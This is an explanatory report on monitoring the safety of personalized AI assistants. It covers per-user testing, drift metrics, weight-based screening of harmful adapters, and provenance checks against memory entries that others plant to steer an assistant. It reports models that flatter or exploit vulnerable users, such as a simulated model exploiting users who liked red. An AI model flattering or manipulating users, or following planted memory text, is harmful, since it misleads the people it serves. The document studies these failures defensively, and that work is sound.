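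Sending one request to each user's configuration finds severe problems more efficiently. Suppose 10,000 of a million answers are harmful. Every user could face a 1% risk, or 2% of users could face a 50% risk. The provider can distinguish these cases by sending a second request to the 10,000 configurations that failed. About 100 will fail again if everyone faces the same risk, compared with about 5,000 if the risk is concentrated. The provider should choose each request at random so that a few especially difficult requests don't make some users look vulnerable. However, a configuration that fails only 2% of the time will nearly always pass the first request.

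Grouping users works only if similar users' systems fail in similar ways, but refusal rates varied widely even among the role-play models that Zhao and colleagues trained with the same procedure. The right way to group users may also be hard to guess. In one simulation by Williams and colleagues, for example, the model learned to exploit users who liked red.

Testing only after large changes has a less obvious weakness, which a calculation about stored profiles illustrates. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, consider a system that updates its profile of a user after every message. They define a margin, the logarithm of how much more probable the system considers the correct entry than a particular wrong one. If each message has a probability of at least ρ of misleadingly favoring the wrong entry, and such messages lower the margin by an average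 of at least γ, then

expected margin after T messages ≤ starting margin − ρ × γ × T

Suppose the system initially favors the correct entry by 20 to 1, a log-odds margin of about 3. If one message in five is misleading and each misleading message lowers the margin by 0.5, the wrong entry catches up after about 30 messages. A rule that triggers a test only when a single message moves the margin by 1 would never trigger one. If the rule instead compared the profile with the last version tested, it would trigger a test after about ten messages.

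Zhang and colleagues study the accuracy of profiles rather than the safety of models, but adapters can accumulate small changes in the same way when each training run starts from the previous version. The size of a change is also a poor predictor of its effect on refusals. When the developer replaces the shared model, every user's configuration changes at once, so this plan temporarily saves no work.

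### The same requests, with and without personalization

If Ruth's configuration fails, personalization may not be the cause, because the shared model sometimes fails too. To check, the provider can send the same requests with and without the personal material, as Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) did in PS-Bench. If Ruth has both memories and an adapter, the provider needs to test four versions: neither, each alone, and both. Testing only the version with both could reveal a problem but wouldn't show what caused it. At 300 requests per version, testing a million such users would require 1.2 billion responses.

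The same method can compare one version of a configuration with the next. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for managing deployed models, defines behavioral drift as

D = probability that the old and new versions choose different outcomes for the same request

The outcomes are categories such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. If an update makes the model answer ten of 300 requests it used to refuse, and refuse ten it used to answer, the refusal rate stays the same, but D is 6.7%, and a reviewer can look at the 20 affected requests. *RADE* recommends using both a fixed set of requests, so that results are comparable over time, and a fresh set that reflects changes in use. D doesn't detect changes in the content of an answer. If the old version corrected Ruth's mistake and the new one agrees with her, both outcomes count as answering.

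Kaplan ran such a test on two small open models, comparing their answers before and after he fine-tuned them on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With 35 harmful requests, changes had to reach 11 to 23 percentage points before the test could reliably detect them. Refusals by one model, Qwen3.5-9B, fell from 87% to 79% after training on entirely correct advice, but the test couldn't distinguish this drop from chance.

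Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. A test that detects a change of 15 points with 35 questions would therefore need about 3,500 to detect 1.5 points. A better judge would hardly help, because most of the noise came from the models' own variation between answers. Differences between training runs on the same data may add more noise. Kaplan's repeated runs agreed within their margins of error, but *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), which examined 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, reports that fine-tuning makes safety results less consistent.

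Safety test results also depend on the model's settings. Qwen3.5-9B can reason before it answers, and an operator can turn this off to save time and money. After training on data in which 75% of the advice was harmful, the model gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off. A provider that tested only the default setting, with reasoning on, would miss nearly all of the damage. Kaplan trained the model on deliberately harmful material, so an ordinary user's adapter would probably change the model much less, but it could still look safe in one mode and unsafe in the other.

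A monitor also needs to report more than an average. In Kaplan's preliminary experiment, a single score across seven kinds of misbehavior did not show the change, because only some kinds had become more common. An average across users can also hide the people most affected, so the provider should track how many configurations exceed a limit. But some of the worst scores can be due to chance. If a million sound configurations each fail an average of one in 1,000 requests, and each is tested on 300 requests, about 15 will fail at least five times by chance.

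Monitoring depends on testing the right situations. Standard tests missed the harm to gullible users in Williams and colleagues' simulations, so test requests should include the system's stored memories of the user and the emotional or practical problems that user is likely to raise.

### Screening adapters without running them

A provider could examine each adapter's weights without generating any responses. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) proposes monitoring fine-tuned models this way, without access to their training data. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) tries to identify what an adapter was trained to do.

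Paul made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. Ten were healthy adapters trained to imitate good answers. Fourteen were trained using DPO with the preferences reversed, so that training favored the worse answer. Eight of those used harmlessness preferences and six used helpfulness preferences. Another ten were made by converting a direction in the model's activations directly into adapter weights, and the last four were left over from a pilot study.

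For each layer, Paul measured the size of the adapter's change, how evenly it was spread over different directions, and how closely its main directions matched those of an average healthy adapter. A simple classifier trained on these measurements to separate healthy adapters from bad ones made no mistakes on the 11 adapters held back for testing. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad adapter gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, was 1.00. The directions were by far the most informative measurement, while size indicated how long an adapter had trained but not what it had been trained to do.

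The adapters with reversed harmlessness preferences gave harmful answers to 26.6% of harmful requests, compared with 11.2% for the healthy adapters. Across 24 adapters, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the rate of harmful answers. Most of that correlation reflects the gap between the healthy and DPO groups, so the score is little help in telling which of two bad adapters is worse.

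The perfect accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. All the healthy adapters were trained by imitation rather than DPO, so the classifier may have learned to recognize DPO instead of harm. If so, it would flag Ruth's adapter, which was trained with DPO only to write short answers. Paul did separate the two DPO groups perfectly, which suggests that the weights also carry information about the training data, but that test used only five adapters. The main test had at most five healthy adapters, and no false alarms among five is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 45%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 healthy adapters with no false alarms.

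The classifier also failed on adapters made with a different training method. After learning from DPO adapters, it rated every activation-based adapter as healthier than every DPO adapter, even though the activation-based ones produced only gibberish. Because they didn't work, this test doesn't show how the classifier would do on working adapters made with other methods. Paul concludes that a monitor needs separate calibration for each training method. The bad adapters were also all made bad on purpose, whereas damage from personalization would be accidental and probably harder to detect.

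Screening takes little computation and doesn't require reading conversations. It could still help a provider choose which adapters to test with real requests, but it doesn't work for personalization that relies on memory.

### Where a memory came from

A provider can check where each memory entry came from. A note that Ruth no longer wants warnings could come from a real change of mind, a sarcastic remark, a preference meant for only one project, or text in a document that someone else wrote to influence her assistant. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in *CAPTURE*.

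Simple rules rely on how old the existing belief is and which channel the new statement came through. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on all such rules against an attacker who imitates real changes as closely as possible:

share of planted claims accepted + share of real changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ measures how well age and channel distinguish planted claims from real changes, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If δ is 0.3, a rule that rejects 10% of real changes must accept at least 60% of planted claims.

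CAPTURE therefore uses the whole history. It can keep an old belief, add a new one, limit a belief to one setting, revise it, quarantine the new claim, or ask the user. Only asking brings in new information, and the system may do it about once every 12 interactions. A quarantined claim can't influence answers, and the system deletes it after about two weeks unless other evidence supports it. The table gives percentages from simulated conversations with 96 test users.

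| Method | Planted claims that influenced the answer | Real changes followed | Jokes, typos and weak hints wrongly stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the latest statement | 51.6 | 85.7 | 41.2 |
| Trust only the user's own channel | 20.0 | 74.1 | 19.6 |
| Standard neural network with the same training labels | 15.9 | 82.1 | 12.4 |
| CAPTURE | 11.5 | 83.5 | 8.9 |

CAPTURE had the best balance, but much of its advantage came from its training labels, because an ordinary network trained on them gained most of the same improvement. When attackers adapted to CAPTURE, their success rate rose to 24.7%. The rate was 22.1% against the rule that trusts only the user's channel, and the difference could be due to chance. Hossain and colleagues also replayed two to three weeks of real conversations from 40 people. CAPTURE kept most of its lead in answer quality, though the planted claims still came from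 the researchers.

An authentic memory can still be unsafe. The memories that weakened refusals in PS-Bench were authentic, so CAPTURE would have had no reason to reject them. If Ruth sincerely dislikes warnings, the system should record that. To control the consequences, CAPTURE separately rejects any answer whose risk exceeds a fixed limit that no memory can change.

### What privacy prevents a provider from seeing

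Monitoring works best with the information that users have most reason to keep private. To monitor vulnerable users separately, for example, a provider would have to know who has a history of self-harm. SiliconANGLE reports that Claude's memory skips sensitive topics unless the user allows them, and never saves information about certain subjects, such as criminal history and immigration status. These limits keep such memories from distorting later answers, but they also give the provider less information for identifying the users at greatest risk.

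A provider can test Ruth's configuration without reading her conversations, but the model's answers may still reveal what is stored about her in memory. The provider could have an automated judge read the answers and record only a pass or fail, but then nobody could check why a configuration failed or whether the judge was wrong. Testing with invented users who resemble real ones avoids exposing private information, but misses whatever is unusual about a real person's history.

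Luo and colleagues describe several ways to protect the data used for personalization, including training on the user's own device and adding random noise to the data that leaves it. The same methods could protect test results. Suppose each of a million phones tests its own configuration, reports the true result with a probability of 75%, and reports the opposite otherwise. If 2% of configurations fail, 26% of the reports will be failures. Because the provider knows the probability of a false report, it can estimate the true failure rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. A failure report from any one phone reveals little about its user, because 94% of such reports come from configurations that passed.

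But this means the provider can't help her either. In a group of 1,000 users, the estimate could be off by about 5 points, so a 2% failure rate would go undetected. Aggregated reports are therefore good at detecting a problem that a new shared model causes for many people, but poor at finding a small group that has been badly affected.

A check that stays on the device can use Ruth's full history and warn her directly. It can't compare her with other users, so it wouldn't detect that a model flatters lonely people and is frank with everyone else. Running hundreds of requests and a capable judge model on a phone takes time and power. A user who wants an unsafe assistant can also turn the check off.

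*Nautilus Compass* (2026) proposes a detector that runs on the user's side and needs no access to the model's weights. Users can write their own examples of behavior to watch for, and each alert shows which example matched. This would suit users who worry about flattery, but those who enjoy it are unlikely to set up an alert for it.

### Going back to an earlier version

When GPT-4o became too flattering, OpenAI could restore one earlier model for everybody. With personalized systems, the provider would first need a record of what each user was running. For Ruth, that record would include the versions of the shared model, her adapter, her memories, the instructions and the filters, along with settings such as whether the model reasons before answering.

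Keeping old copies of each user's adapter, so that a damaged one can be replaced, requires a manageable amount of storage. Twelve monthly copies of an 8-megabyte adapter for each of a million users take 96 terabytes, and the 32,000-parameter adapters proposed in *Beyond Retrieval* would take less than one terabyte. But restoring an old adapter removes everything useful it has learned since, and an adapter made for one shared model may not work properly with that model's replacement. If the ratings that damaged the adapter remain in the user's training data, the next update could damage it again.

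Memory looks easier to repair because a person can read and delete it. Hossain and colleagues make every entry in their system visible, editable and deletable. Luo and colleagues note that OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's computer, keeps preferences in plain text files, so versions are easy to track. But deleting a note doesn't remove its influence from a summary or an adapter made from it. Old copies also create a privacy problem, because a memory Ruth has deleted may survive in backups.

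Pooled training is the hardest to reverse for one person, because the provider has to either restore an older model for all users or retrain without that person's data.

Providers also need to record which version of the safety test each model passed, or they could mistake a change in the test for a change in the model. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that a dataset that had once produced a passing model now produced a failing one with the same settings. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again.

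### What developers do now

Most of the monitoring described so far is still research or a proposal. In March 2026, the US standards agency NIST reported repeated calls for more guidance on how to monitor deployed AI systems with methods such as field studies and incident tracking. Its report drew on three workshops and a literature review (NIST, 2026).

Some developers test each fine-tuned model before its first use. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company checks every finished model in 13 categories, including threats, illicit advice and instructions for self-harm, and blocks a model that fails too often in any of them. None of the categories covers flattery or agreement with false claims. OpenAI keeps usable copies of the model from the last three passes over the training data, so a customer can return to an earlier stage of the same training job. The company is winding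 down its fine-tuning service, which no longer accepts new customers.

Microsoft screens both the training data and the finished model. According to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers models from the GPT-4 era, the tests run in a private workspace for each customer and look for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. Customers can't change the thresholds. Microsoft stores only the verdict on whether the customer may deploy the model, which protects the customer's data but leaves little evidence for a later investigation.

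These checks are for businesses that fine-tune a model for a particular purpose, so one test may cover thousands of users. A provider with an adapter for every user would have to run these checks far more often. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025) reports that Anthropic did extensive safety testing before the rollout to confirm that memory wouldn't reinforce harmful patterns, make Claude too accommodating or help users get around safeguards. Testing the feature before release doesn't establish how each user's memory will affect Claude a year later.

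OpenAI also monitors how people use its models. Its *Safety checks* recommends that companies attach a scrambled identifier for the end user to each request, so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole company. The identifiers are optional, don't carry over between sessions, and currently serve mainly to restrict suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. The system is designed to find dangerous users and would probably never flag a person whose assistant has become too agreeable, because that person does nothing suspicious.

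### Who is responsible when another company personalizes the model?

Suppose a health company builds a chatbot for retired nurses on OpenAI's model and adds its own memory system. OpenAI can test the model and screen the requests it receives, but may not know how the company chooses memories. The company can see the memories but can't inspect the model's weights. If a third firm supplies the memory software, it may see neither the model nor the final answers.

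Under its published arrangement for fine-tuning, OpenAI runs its own checks and tells customers to evaluate the model for their particular use. This is sensible, because OpenAI can't know what counts as a safe dose warning in every medical product. But passing both sets of tests at launch doesn't settle who should test the model again after its memory system has collected a year of notes.

A workable rule would be that whoever changes a component tests it, and the company offering the finished product tests the combination. That company is usually the only one able to run Ruth's full configuration and contact her if something goes wrong. It would need advance notice of the developer's changes to the shared model, and the developer would need reports of failures that begin in that model. If the model's weights are downloadable, the original developer may not know the product exists, and cannot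 withdraw a version that someone else has already copied and adapted.
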